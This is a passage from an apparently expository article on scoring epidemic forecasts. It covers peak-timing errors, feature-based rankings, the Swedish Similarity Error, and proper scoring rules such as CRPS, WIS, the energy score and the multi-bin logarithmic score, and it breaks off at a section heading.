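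Thresholds also affect whether a forecast is judged correct. The CDC had expected the RSV peak to be within 20% of the previous season's. The peak fell from 3.9 to 3.0 admissions per 100,000, a 23% drop, but the CDC described it as approximately 20% and counted the prediction as correct. That seems reasonable for a public outlook, but it would draw objections in a contest between forecasters.

The peak week needs no threshold, but it depends on a single count. If three successive weeks have 96, 100 and 98 cases, adding three late reports to the last week moves the peak by a week. A batch of old cases entered together can move it much further. In the ten-week outbreak, the 200 old cases entered in week 9 make that week the observed peak. The half-height forecast then misses the observed peak by five weeks, and the very late forecast misses it by only one. Sweden's COVID-19 curve has a false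 peak of this kind in week 39 of 2022, when some regions registered old cases.

The timing of the peak can also depend on which data are used. Hyder and colleagues compared the number of positive influenza tests in Quebec with the percentage of tests that were positive. The two series peaked in the same week in about half the seasons and one or two weeks apart in the others.

Some epidemics have two peaks. A summary from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) describes the 2025–26 US flu season as two waves, with influenza A peaking in late December and influenza B in March. Suppose two such waves peak at 100 and 98 cases, and a forecast gets the dates right but predicts peaks of 98 and 100. Its counts are almost perfect, but its peak week is wrong by more than two months. Reporting each wave separately would avoid this, but it requires deciding how large a bump counts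 as a wave.

Which peak counts as the season's highest can also depend on when the season is taken to begin. COVID-19 admissions in the US peaked for the winter at 2.0 per 100,000 in early January 2026, but they had reached 2.6 in early September 2025, so a season counted from August would have peaked in September.

Even a well-defined peak does not show the season's total or how that total varies by age. *Influenza Activity in the United States* (Budd, 2026) reports that the highest weekly rate of influenza admissions in 2025–26 was about level with the previous record, while the cumulative rate was only the third highest. The cumulative rate ranked first for children aged 5 to 17 but only sixth for adults aged 50 to 64. A forecast could get the peak right and still mislead both a paediatric ward and a planner ordering supplies for the whole winter.

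### Six methods and eight features

Tabataba and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on the 2013–14 season. Each week, every method predicted the rest of the season in each of ten US regions. The team then compared eight features, but not the total number of cases. The features were peak height, peak week, the week and slope of take-off, the length and start of the intense period, speed, and the start of the season.

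For each feature, they calculated six error measures: MAE, RMSE, MAPE, symmetric MAPE, median percentage error and median symmetric percentage error. The errors for each feature come from forecasts made in different weeks of the same season.

The six methods were versions of one algorithm. It searches a library of 2,205 simulated epidemics for the curve closest to the counts so far, and the rest of that curve becomes the forecast. The odd-numbered versions measure closeness by Jaccard distance and the even-numbered ones by Euclidean distance. (So the team that distrusted general distance functions as scores used two of them to choose its forecasts.)

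The versions also differ in trimming, which means cutting off the first weeks of a library curve so that it starts at about the same number of cases as the data. Methods 1 and 2 don't trim. Methods 3 and 4 search for the best place to cut, and methods 5 and 6 always cut the first five weeks.

For peak height in Region 1, which is New England, Tabataba and colleagues ranked the methods as follows:

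| Method | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Symmetric MAPE | Median % error | Median symmetric % error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4.17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4.17 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.17 |

Method 2 ranks fifth by mean absolute error but second by median percentage error. On average it missed the peak height by 4,825 cases, or 470%, while its median error was 140%. Some of its forecasts must have had peaks that were far too high, which raise the average a lot but barely affect the median. So even when we compare features instead of whole curves, we still have to choose an error measure.

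The ranks also don't show how poor all these forecasts were. Even Method 4, which came first by five of the six measures, had an average error of 290% of the observed peak.

That peak was about 1,025 cases, judging by the ratio of the published MAE to MAPE. If the 1,000-case threshold for intensity duration also applied in Region 1, and the peak had been revised down by 3%, there would have been no intensity duration to measure.

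No method was best on all eight features. In Region 1, method 4 was first or joint first on five of them, but fifth on the take-off week and fourth on the length of the intense period. Method 1 was last on five features but first on the take-off week.

The team averaged each method's ranks over the error measures, then over the features and finally over the ten regions. A lower number is better:

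| Trimming | Jaccard distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 (method 1) | 3.50 (method 2) |
| Best place to cut | 2.64 (method 3) | 2.62 (method 4) |
| Always five weeks | 2.58 (method 5) | 2.72 (method 6) |

Trimming mattered far more than the distance function. It improved the average rank by about one place, whereas Jaccard and Euclidean distance had similar average ranks, 3.02 and 2.95. For forecasts one week ahead, trimming reduced the MAE by about 30%, while using Euclidean instead of Jaccard distance reduced it by 7–9%. The two ways of trimming gave almost identical errors.

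Trimming moves a library curve along the time axis, so in this test aligning the curves well mattered more than choosing the right formula for comparing them. However, this concerns the search for a matching curve, and someone scoring a finished forecast cannot move it.

### Does averaging the ranks help?

Tabataba and colleagues recommend using average ranks to summarise many features and error measures without relying on any one of them.

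For peak height, methods 2 and 5 tie with an average rank of 4.17. The team prefers method 5 because its ranks vary less. They also warn against relying on the two median measures alone. Without those measures, method 5 leads with an average rank of 3.75, against 5.0 for method 2.

But the table also counts one measure twice. Each season has only one observed peak height, so MAPE here is MAE divided by a constant. The team left out MASE for this reason. If we also leave out MAPE, method 2 leads by 4.0 to 4.2.

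Dropping another method from the comparison can also break the tie between methods 2 and 5, even though their forecasts stay the same. Without method 1, the worst of the six, method 5 moves up a place on median percentage error and leads method 2, 4.0 to 4.17.

Separate features can also measure much the same thing. Peak height, take-off slope and speed all depend heavily on how high the curve rises, and ranking the methods by speed gives almost the same order as ranking them by peak height. A method that gets the height right therefore scores well on three of the eight features.

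Hyndman and Koehler's objection to ranks applies here too. Method 6 had a symmetric MAPE of 0.896 and method 4 had 0.899, while method 5 had an RMSE of 5,335 cases and method 2 had 9,770. Each pair is one place apart in its ranking, although the second gap is proportionally much larger.

The averages over regions are fragile too. Method 5 has the best overall average, 2.58, but without Region 2 its average would be 2.67 and it would drop to fourth. Region 6 barely distinguished the methods, as all three Euclidean versions averaged 1.29 and all three Jaccard versions 2.21. Tabataba and colleagues treat the four methods that trim as equally good and exclude only methods 1 and 2, and their data support no finer distinction.

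Averaging a method's rank over the season can also hide when the method is useful. In Region 1, method 5 had the best average rank for the peak week, but methods 4 and 6 were best for the first eight weeks of forecasts and method 1 was best for the next seven. Anyone ordering supplies early would have wanted method 4 or 6. The team therefore also ranks the methods separately for each week in which they made a forecast, and calls this horizon ranking.

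Tabataba and colleagues admit that ranks "conceal the information about error gaps". They suggest first sorting methods into broad groups by the MAPE of their one-week forecasts. Their six methods had MAPEs between 0.21 and 0.39, while ARIMA, a standard statistical method, had 0.77 and fell into a worse group. This grouping is sensible, but it relies again on a week-by-week measure to decide which differences are large.

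### A single score from several features

*Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic* (Darabi, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) combined errors instead of ranks. The Public Health Agency of Sweden had published simulated COVID-19 curves for policymakers between December 2020 and March 2023. Eleven rounds gave daily numbers for up to three scenarios each, 27 scenarios in total. The scenarios made different assumptions about how the disease would spread, so they weren't all meant as forecasts, but the researchers compared every one with a seven-day average of observed cases.

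Their Similarity Error uses the timing of the peak, the area under the curve and the slopes before and after the peak. The area is close to the total number of cases. The errors are:

- Timing: zero if the two peaks are at most 14 days apart. Beyond that it is (days apart − 14) / 14, so it reaches 1 at 28 days.
- Area: |A′ − A| / A, where A is the observed area and A′ the simulated one.
- Rise: the same relative error for the slope of a straight line from the start of the curve to its peak.
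- Decline: the same for the line from the peak to the end.

They cap each error E at 1 and take a weighted average of those that are defined:

Similarity Error = Σ w · min(1, E) / Σ w

The timing error has a weight of 1 if the simulated peak is early or on time and 2 if it is late. The rise has a weight of 2 and the decline 1. The weight of the area depends on the numbers of cases:

w = max(1, ⌊log₁₀ A⌋) × max(1, ⌊log₁₀ |A′ − A|⌋)

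where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. An observed area of 500,000 and a difference of 50,000 give a weight of 5 × 4, or 20.

To test the Similarity Error, the researchers looked at the 27 curves and judged six of them to be similar to the observed ones. They then used ROC analysis to test how well each error measure separated these six from the rest. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen similar curve has a lower error than a randomly chosen dissimilar one, so guessing would give 50%. The area was 97% for the Similarity Error, 82% for DTW, 79% for Euclidean distance and 77% for MAPE.

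The Similarity Error had an advantage in this test because the researchers tuned it on the same 27 curves they used to report its performance. They tried versions with three and with five features, each under three weighting schemes, and kept the one that best matched their visual judgements. They also used these curves to choose 0.54 as the threshold for calling a curve similar. With only six similar curves, a little tuning can improve the results considerably. A fair comparison would need new curves and preferably other judges.

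Most of the Similarity Error's success seems to come from the area error, which accounts for 76% to 93% of the total weight in Darabi and colleagues' breakdown of the scores. Pairing each of the six similar curves with each of the 21 dissimilar ones gives 126 pairs. The full Similarity Error puts 123 of them in the right order, and the area error alone puts 118 (94%) in the right order, still well ahead of DTW. One scenario in the tenth round peaked at least four weeks late, but the researchers judged it similar by eye, and it also counted as similar on their measure. Both scenarios in the eleventh round peaked within two weeks of the observed date but still scored 0.96, mainly because their totals were off by at least 100%.

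The results for DTW and Euclidean distance need careful interpretation because the rounds covered waves of very different sizes. The published weights imply more than a million observed cases in the ninth round and fewer than 100,000 in the thirteenth. The ninth-round scenario had the best Similarity Error, 0.03, and its total was only about 1% out. DTW classified it as dissimilar, but classified both thirteenth-round scenarios as similar even though their totals were at least 100% out. This is probably because DTW adds up errors in cases, or squared cases here, so a close match to a huge wave can have a larger distance than a poor match to a small one. This doesn't show that DTW would do badly at ranking several forecasts of the same outbreak.

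The ten-week outbreak exposes another problem with the weights. With a two-week window, the Similarity Errors are:

| Counts | Half-height | Flat | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| A thousand times larger | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Multiplying every count by a thousand doesn't change the quality of the forecasts, but it makes the area's weight much larger. The flat forecast then ties with the late one, and all four qualify as similar under the Swedish threshold. A bigger error in the total can improve the score, because it can increase the area's weight and reduce the effect of a bad timing error. Darabi and colleagues used the same weights and threshold for the whole of Sweden and for its regions, so a regional score doesn't mean quite the same thing as a national one.

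The flat forecast's score also depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, because all its weeks tie for the peak. The table gives the scores for a program that picks the first week. If it picked the last, the score for the original counts would be 0.69 instead of 0.41, on the other side of the threshold.

Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a single peak, that its straight-line slopes are crude, and that its weights are partly subjective. It also leaves out peak height as a separate feature, which they suggest adding, so it could miss very different demands on hospitals in two scenarios with similar totals. Tabataba and colleagues had included peak height but left out the total.

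### Keeping the errors separate

Hyder and colleagues avoided weights by reporting four errors separately: the percentage error of the whole curve, the error in the peak week, the error in the duration and the percentage error in the peak height. Their model simulates individual residents of Montreal. They fitted it to the 1998–99 influenza season and used it to forecast six later seasons.

With the original scaling from 1998–99, the forecast peak was always within three weeks of the observed peak. The error in peak height was about 20% or less in half the seasons and between 40% and 95% in the rest. The model underestimated the duration by up to eight weeks.

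Hyder and colleagues also tried rescaling the simulated curve each week to fit the newest counts. This gave a better overall fit by the end of each season but made the forecasts of some features less accurate. The peak week could be off by six weeks, and the duration could be 14 weeks too short. They explain that they had optimised the fit of the whole curve, which can improve some features at the expense of others. A forecaster who looked only at the overall error would have preferred the rescaled forecasts, even early in the season, when their peak dates were less reliable.

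Multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't move its peak, so rescaling probably affected the peak week through another threshold. Hyder and colleagues aligned each simulated epidemic with the observed one at the start of the season, which they defined as the first two consecutive weeks with at least five positive tests. A curve with larger numbers reaches five sooner, so rescaling it changes where it starts and therefore the date of its peak after alignment. The alignment also means that their peak-week error measures only the error in the time from the start of the epidemic to its peak, so a forecast that put the whole epidemic a month late could still have had a peak-week error of zero.

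## Scoring forecasts that state probabilities

All the measures so far compare the observed curve with a single forecast curve, which often can't show everything a forecaster knows. Suppose that before the ten-week outbreak begins, a forecaster is sure that cases will peak at 100 but thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 4 or week 6. The forecaster's two possible curves are the observed curve and the late forecast. Their average has two humps of 60 cases, which the forecaster considers impossible, and submitting only one of the two curves hides the doubt about the date.

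The absolute error of a forecast for a single week ignores the uncertainty the forecast states. Two forecasts might both predict 80 admissions, one with a 90% interval of 65 to 95 and the other with a 90% interval of 30 to 150. If 120 patients arrive, both have an absolute error of 40, although only the second forecast's interval included 120.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a growing consensus that epidemic forecasts should include a measure of uncertainty. Scoring such a forecast requires comparing its whole distribution with the single count that occurred.

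### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(F, y) takes a stated distribution F and an outcome y and returns a number. Suppose that lower is better and that the forecaster believes the outcome Y will follow the distribution G. The rule is proper if, for every F and G,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)]

where E is the average over outcomes drawn from G. The forecaster then can't expect to gain by stating anything other than G. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Stating something you don't believe in order to improve your expected score is called hedging.

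Some sensible-looking rules are improper. One might score a forecast by the average distance between its simulated values and the observed count. Suppose a forecaster thinks every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Stating this honestly gives an expected score of 33.3 cases, but claiming to be certain of 50 gives 25. The rule therefore rewards false certainty. (The example comes, on a scale from 0 to 1, from Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*.)

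### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

LogS(F, y) = ln p(y)

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the observed outcome. Higher is better, and a perfect score is 0. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 30% scores −1.20. The score is strictly proper, but it is minus infinity if the forecaster gave the outcome no probability. The CDC's FluSight contest avoided this by cutting scores off at −10. Bracher and colleagues note that this makes the score improper. Once a probability is below about 0.000045, reducing it to zero doesn't lower the score, so a forecaster can gain by moving it to another outcome.

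The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the stated probability that the count will be x or less:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The indicator 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form takes the improper rule above, the average distance between a draw and the observed count, and subtracts half the average distance between two draws. This subtraction removes the reward for false certainty. In the example of counts from 0 to 100, the honest forecast now has an expected score of 16.7, while the certain one still has 25.

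For a point forecast m, F(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at m. F(x) differs from the indicator only between m and y, where the squared difference is 1, so the integral is |m − y|. The CRPS of a point forecast is therefore its absolute error, so point and probabilistic forecasts can be scored on the same scale.

The forecaster from the week-by-week comparison, who gave equal probability to 50, 60 and 190 cases, can expect a better score from stating the whole distribution than from stating one number. The best single number, 60, has an expected absolute error of 46.7 cases, while the full distribution has an expected CRPS of 31.1.

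### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters often submit quantiles instead of a complete distribution. For example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the count will be at or below the 0.25 quantile. The central 50% prediction interval runs from the 0.25 quantile to the 0.75 quantile.

For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, the interval score is

IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

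with no penalty if y is inside. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) IS(αₖ)] / (K + ½)

Suppose the forecaster who predicted 80 with a 90% interval of 30 to 150 also gave a 50% interval of 60 to 100, and the observed count is 120. The median misses by 40, and half of that is 20. The 50% interval is 40 wide and misses by 20, so its interval score is 40 + 4 × 20 = 120, and multiplying by its weight of 0.25 gives 30. The 90% interval contains the observed count, so its score is its width, also 120, and multiplying by its weight of 0.05 gives 6. The three terms sum to 56, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 22.4 cases.

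| Part of the forecast | Spread | Penalty for predicting too few | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 80 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% interval, 60 to 100 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 90% interval, 30 to 150 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| WIS | 6.4 | 16.0 | 22.4 |

The more confident forecaster, with intervals of 75 to 85 and 65 to 95, scores 33.6, of which only 1.6 comes from the width of the intervals. If exactly 80 patients had arrived, the confident forecaster would have scored 1.6 and the cautious one 6.4. Narrower intervals therefore improve the score only when the outcome falls close enough to them.

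The WIS is also the average of a separate score for each quantile. For the 0.95 quantile, the penalty is 1.9 for each case by which the observed count exceeds the quantile and 0.1 for each case by which it falls below. The WIS is proper because moving a quantile away from the value the forecaster believes in raises the expected penalty or leaves it unchanged. With many evenly spaced quantiles, the WIS approximates the CRPS. The usual set of 23 quantiles, made up of the median and the endpoints of 11 intervals, puts slightly more weight on the tails.

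### Should a near miss count?

The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the exact outcome, while CRPS and WIS also depend on how close the rest of the distribution is to it. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds when 190 are needed. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The lower forecast has the better logarithmic score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its longer tail gives exactly 190 a probability of about 1 in 12,000 instead of 1 in 16,000. The higher forecast has the better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9.

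A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the lower forecast and 128 under the higher one. Both are far too few, but 128 is clearly more useful. Bracher and colleagues think this makes WIS or CRPS attractive when outbreaks are hard to predict. They accept that the logarithmic score may be more suitable if a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

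In a comparison of 26 models from the 2016–17 FluSight contest, the weighted interval score (WIS) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) agreed almost perfectly. Two models did fairly well on both but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. Their central predictions were good, but their tails were too thin. The same three models were nevertheless best on every score.

Coverage is a simpler check. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% intervals. But coverage alone isn't enough to rank forecasts. In the same contest, 88% of outcomes fell inside the SARIMA model's 80% intervals for one-week forecasts, and 100% fell inside the KCDE model's. SARIMA's coverage was closer to the target, but KCDE had the lower average WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, with intervals of similar width.

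### The distance behind a score

Each proper score implies a distance between distributions. If outcomes follow G and the forecaster states F, the expected loss from not stating G is

- for the logarithmic score, Σ g ln(g/f), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where g and f are the true and stated probabilities of each outcome
- for CRPS, ∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx, the Cramér distance.

These distributions cover the possible counts in one week, whereas the earlier comparison of shares used distributions of cases over the weeks.

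The forecaster who expected 50, 60 or 190 raised the expected CRPS from 31.1 to 46.7 cases by stating only 60. The difference of 15.6 is the Cramér distance between the stated and believed distributions. Stating probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% would have worsened the expected logarithmic score by 0.20 and the expected CRPS by 7.2 cases. If the highest possibility were 100 instead of 190, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss under the logarithmic score, would still be 0.20, but the Cramér distance would fall to 2.3 cases because the underweighted outcome would be closer to the others.

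Many other distances between distributions don't correspond to a proper score. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues studied divergences that compare a forecast distribution with the distribution of k observations. They call a divergence k-proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. The Cramér distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Brier divergence (the sum of squared differences between probabilities) are k-proper for every k.

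The Wasserstein, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Hellinger distances can reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe. With one observation, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance between the forecast and the observed count, which is the improper rule described earlier. In simulations, a forecast with too little spread still scored better than the true distribution with up to 25 observations. Under the Hellinger distance, someone who believed an event had a 25% chance could score better by stating 10%, for example with samples of one, two or ten.

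All three distances become proper as the number of independent observations grows without limit. This helps little when scoring one week's count, which is a single observation. It doesn't clearly justify using them for whole epidemic curves either, because the thousands of cases in one outbreak aren't independent. If the season starts early, for example, most of them occur earlier.

### Comparing two forecasts with each other

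Propriety matters less when an analyst only wants to know how much two forecasts differ, because the analyst isn't scoring either one against an outcome. WIS is unsuitable for this, since it compares a distribution with a single number. The Cramér and Wasserstein distances compare two distributions directly.

*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) splits both distances into differences in location and spread. Suppose the 50% interval is 60 to 100 in one forecast and 90 to 110 in another. The lower ends differ by 30 and the upper ends by 10, which makes 40 in total. Both ends are at least 10 higher in the second forecast, so an upward shift accounts for 20 of that total. The difference in width accounts for the other 20. Averaging each part over all coverage levels and halving the results gives the decomposition of the Wasserstein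 distance. For normal distributions, the Cramér distance gives less weight to differences in spread than the Wasserstein distance does.

Zhang and Venkatramanan's student poster *Quantifying Epidemic Forecast Diversity and Change Through Optimal Transport* applied the Wasserstein distance to forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. In the one-day forecasts, one model stood out because of the spread of its forecast. At a longer horizon, a different model stood out because it predicted rising hospitalisations while the others predicted a fall. The distances also seemed to grow with the size of the epidemic, so comparing them across places or dates would require some scaling.

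Combining models that disagree more doesn't necessarily produce a better forecast. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) recombined models from the European COVID-19 hub and found no clear link between how far apart the members' predictions were and how well the ensemble performed. Adding members improved performance, mostly up to three or four.

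### Good weekly scores for impossible curves

Averaging weekly scores ignores how the weeks fit together. The forecaster who was unsure about the peak week gave equal probability to the observed curve and the late one. Imagine a second forecaster who gives equal probability to these two curves:

| Curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
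| High | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 420 |
| Low | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 160 |

For each week, both forecasters assign the same probabilities to the same two counts, which in week 4 are 20 and 100. Their average CRPS is therefore the same, 6.5 cases, and their WIS values would match for any set of quantiles. But the first forecaster expects one outbreak of 290 cases, while the second expects either a double-peaked outbreak of 420 or a small one of 160. The usual forecast chart, a median line inside a shaded band, would look the same for both.

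The energy score extends CRPS to whole curves. Bay, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*, define it for N equally likely simulated curves X₁ to X_N as

ES = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − y‖ − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖

where y is the observed curve and ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean distance. With only one week, this is the CRPS.

For the forecaster with the observed and late curves, the distances from the data are 0 and 127.3, which average 63.6. The curves are also 127.3 from each other, and subtracting a quarter of that distance gives an energy score of 63.6 − 31.8 = 31.8. The high and low curves are each 90 from the data and 127.3 from each other, so the second forecaster scores 90 − 31.8 = 58.2. The energy score therefore distinguishes two forecasts that the weekly scores can't tell apart.

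The energy score is strictly proper for whole curves, while an average of weekly scores is only proper. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting animal movements, explains that the expected energy score is half the squared energy distance between the forecast and the true distribution, plus a term that the forecaster can't change. For a single week, half the squared energy distance is the Cramér distance.

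Bay and colleagues tested this on a simulated epidemic in which each infectious person infects 2.5 others at the start. They generated 100 curves of 60 time points, then made a second set by shuffling the values at each time point among the curves. Shuffling makes the curves jagged but leaves the quantiles at each time point unchanged. Over 200 repetitions, the WIS was the same for both sets, while the energy score was better on average for the unshuffled curves. Few working models produce curves as jagged as the shuffled ones, so the test doesn't show how well the energy score separates two plausible models.

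The variogram score concentrates on the relationships between weeks:

VS = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²

where i and j are weeks, X is a curve drawn from the forecast, w is a weight that the analyst chooses, and p is a positive power. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes it as more sensitive than the energy score to errors in how the values depend on each other. Take weeks 4 and 6 with p = 1 and a weight of 1. The observed counts differ by 80, and so do the counts in both of the first forecaster's curves, so this pair adds nothing to the score. In the high and low curves, weeks 4 and 6 are equal, so the same pair adds 80², or 6,400.

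However, adding 1,000 cases to every week of a forecast leaves its variogram score unchanged. The late forecast would also get a perfect score for weeks 4 and 6, because the score doesn't depend on which of the two weeks is higher. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) points out that the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It works best alongside a score that takes the level of the curve into account.

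### Epidemic uses of the energy score

The energy score is still uncommon in epidemic forecasting. Bay and colleagues applied it to the 2023–24 projections of the US Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, which had begun collecting simulated curves. They also extended it to several outcomes at once, such as hospitalisations and deaths, with a scaling factor to stop the larger counts from dominating. The numbers for different outcomes must come from the same simulation, because mixing simulations destroys the relationships between outcomes that the score is supposed to test.

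Other epidemic studies have used the score to evaluate forecasts jointly across places or virus variants instead of weeks. *A real-time regional model for COVID-19* applied it to predictions for Norway's regions. The SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub uses it for variant shares, and *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026) follows the hub's rules. Software is no longer an obstacle. According to the guide *Scoring multivariate forecasts*, scoringutils, a package that epidemic forecasters use, calculates both the energy and variogram scores by default for joint forecasts.

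The logarithmic score can also cover several weeks at once if a model gives a joint probability density. *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes with application to epidemics* (2025) uses this joint score to compare four models on simulated data. But many epidemic models produce only a collection of curves, and it is difficult to estimate a density for whole curves from these curves alone.

### Peak forecasts and the multi-bin score

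A collection of simulated curves also gives a distribution for any feature of the epidemic. *PathFM* (2026), which forecasts general time series, applies CRPS to each curve's maximum, its total and the first time it crosses a threshold. The forecaster with the observed and late curves has a CRPS of zero for peak height and total cases, because both curves have the right values. The forecaster with the high and low curves has a CRPS of 12.5 cases for the peak and 65 for the total. If a curve never crosses the threshold, *PathFM* sets the crossing time to one step after the forecast ends. This keeps the score finite but makes it depend on where the forecast stops.

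Teams in the CDC's influenza contests directly assigned a probability to each possible value of seven features, three seasonal targets and four weekly ones (Bracher, 2019, *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*). The weekly targets were the percentages of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide.

The contests scored these forecasts with a more forgiving version of the logarithmic score:

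MBLogS(F, y) = ln [p(y − d) + … + p(y) + … + p(y + d)]

For onset and peak weeks, d was 1, so the probability given to the week before or after the observed one also counted. For activity levels, d was 5 bins, or half a percentage point. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) gives the example of a season that peaks in week 20, for which a team gave weeks 19, 20 and 21 probabilities of 10%, 30% and 20%. The score is ln 0.6, or −0.51, whereas the ordinary logarithmic score would be ln 0.3, or −1.20.

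Supporters argued that the tolerance measured "accuracy of practical significance" and made scores less sensitive to data revisions. Both are reasonable aims, but the score is improper. Suppose a forecaster believes weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely to be the peak. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected score of −0.27, while claiming to be certain of week 4 gives a perfect 0 whichever of the three is the peak.

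In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster believes the peak has a one in three chance of falling in week 4 and a one in six chance of falling in each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6. The best strategy is to split the forecast equally between weeks 3 and 5 and give week 4 zero probability. That forecast would badly mislead a health official about what the forecaster believed.

Bracher then altered real forecasts from the Los Alamos National Laboratory for the 2016–17 season to take advantage of the rule. The average score improved for all seven targets, for example from −0.48 to −0.43 for the peak week and from −0.30 to −0.19 for activity one week ahead. Some of the altered forecasts became rows of spikes with gaps between them. Bracher doubts that any team gamed the score deliberately, but a team that tunes its model to the contest score could do so by accident.

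FluSight used the multi-bin score until its 2018–19 edition and then returned to the ordinary logarithmic score, with the cut-off at −10. The multi-bin score was meant to give credit for near misses, but CRPS also does this and is a proper rule. When the outcomes are whole weeks, the CRPS integral becomes a sum over weeks. For the forecaster who thought weeks 3, 4 and 5 equally likely, the honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.44 weeks, which is better than the 0.67 expected from claiming certainty about week 4. WIS also agreed closely with the multi-bin score among the 26 FluSight models.

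*Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, the Hong Kong study, scores its peak and total forecasts with the logarithmic score and WIS, and separately counts how many point forecasts were close enough to be considered accurate. Because some seasons have no meaningful peak, a peak forecast in a quiet period counts as accurate if the model predicted no epidemic.

### How forecast hubs score now

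WIS has become the usual score in epidemic forecasting hubs, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the "de facto standard". In *Metro-level Forecasts of Influenza During the 2025-2026 Season*, Flu MetroCast Hub promised to score city-level forecasts in real time with measures such as WIS and to carry out a pre-registered evaluation at the end of the season. Pre-registration makes it harder to choose a score after seeing the results.

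FluSight's 2025–26 rules allow forecasts for the week before the reference date, but the CDC leaves these out of its summary scores because the hospital figures for that week come out on deadline day. The CDC still encourages teams to submit them, since they can reveal calibration problems. FluSight began accepting quantile forecasts of emergency department visits in October 2025.

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) assessed forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), relative WIS and coverage. In 2021–22, only 6 of 23 models did better than a simple baseline.

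Relative WIS adjusts for missing forecasts. WIS is measured in cases, so a team that submits only in quiet weeks will get a low average without forecasting especially well. For each pair of models, analysts therefore divide one model's average WIS by the other's, using only the forecasts that both submitted. They take the geometric mean of each model's ratios and usually scale the result so that a baseline has the value 1. A model with a relative WIS of 0.8 then has roughly 20% less error than the baseline, after adjusting for which forecasts each model submitted.

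Differences in population raise a similar problem, because large states can dominate the average WIS. The forecasting group Delphi therefore includes average WIS per head of population in its influenza report *Recent scores* (2026). Other evaluators calculate WIS on the logarithms of the counts, an approach that *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* examines.

A season's average score can also hide poor forecasts in the weeks when accuracy mattered most. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), the CDC combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups and warned that accuracy had declined that season when admissions were changing rapidly. Evaluators can find such failures by scoring those weeks separately. To score whole epidemic curves with the energy score, they need a hub that collects forecasts as whole curves. Weekly quantiles aren't enough, because they don't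 show which count in one week goes with which count in the next.

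## How much should a mistimed peak cost?

The late forecast matches the observed curve except that it comes later. Mean absolute error (MAE) ranks it behind a forecast with no peak, while dynamic time warping (DTW), which matches similar weeks of the two curves before comparing them, gives it a perfect score. Proper scoring rules don't resolve this disagreement. Forecasters get their best expected score under these rules by reporting what they believe, but the rules don't determine how many misplaced cases should count as much as a week of delay.

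### The double penalty

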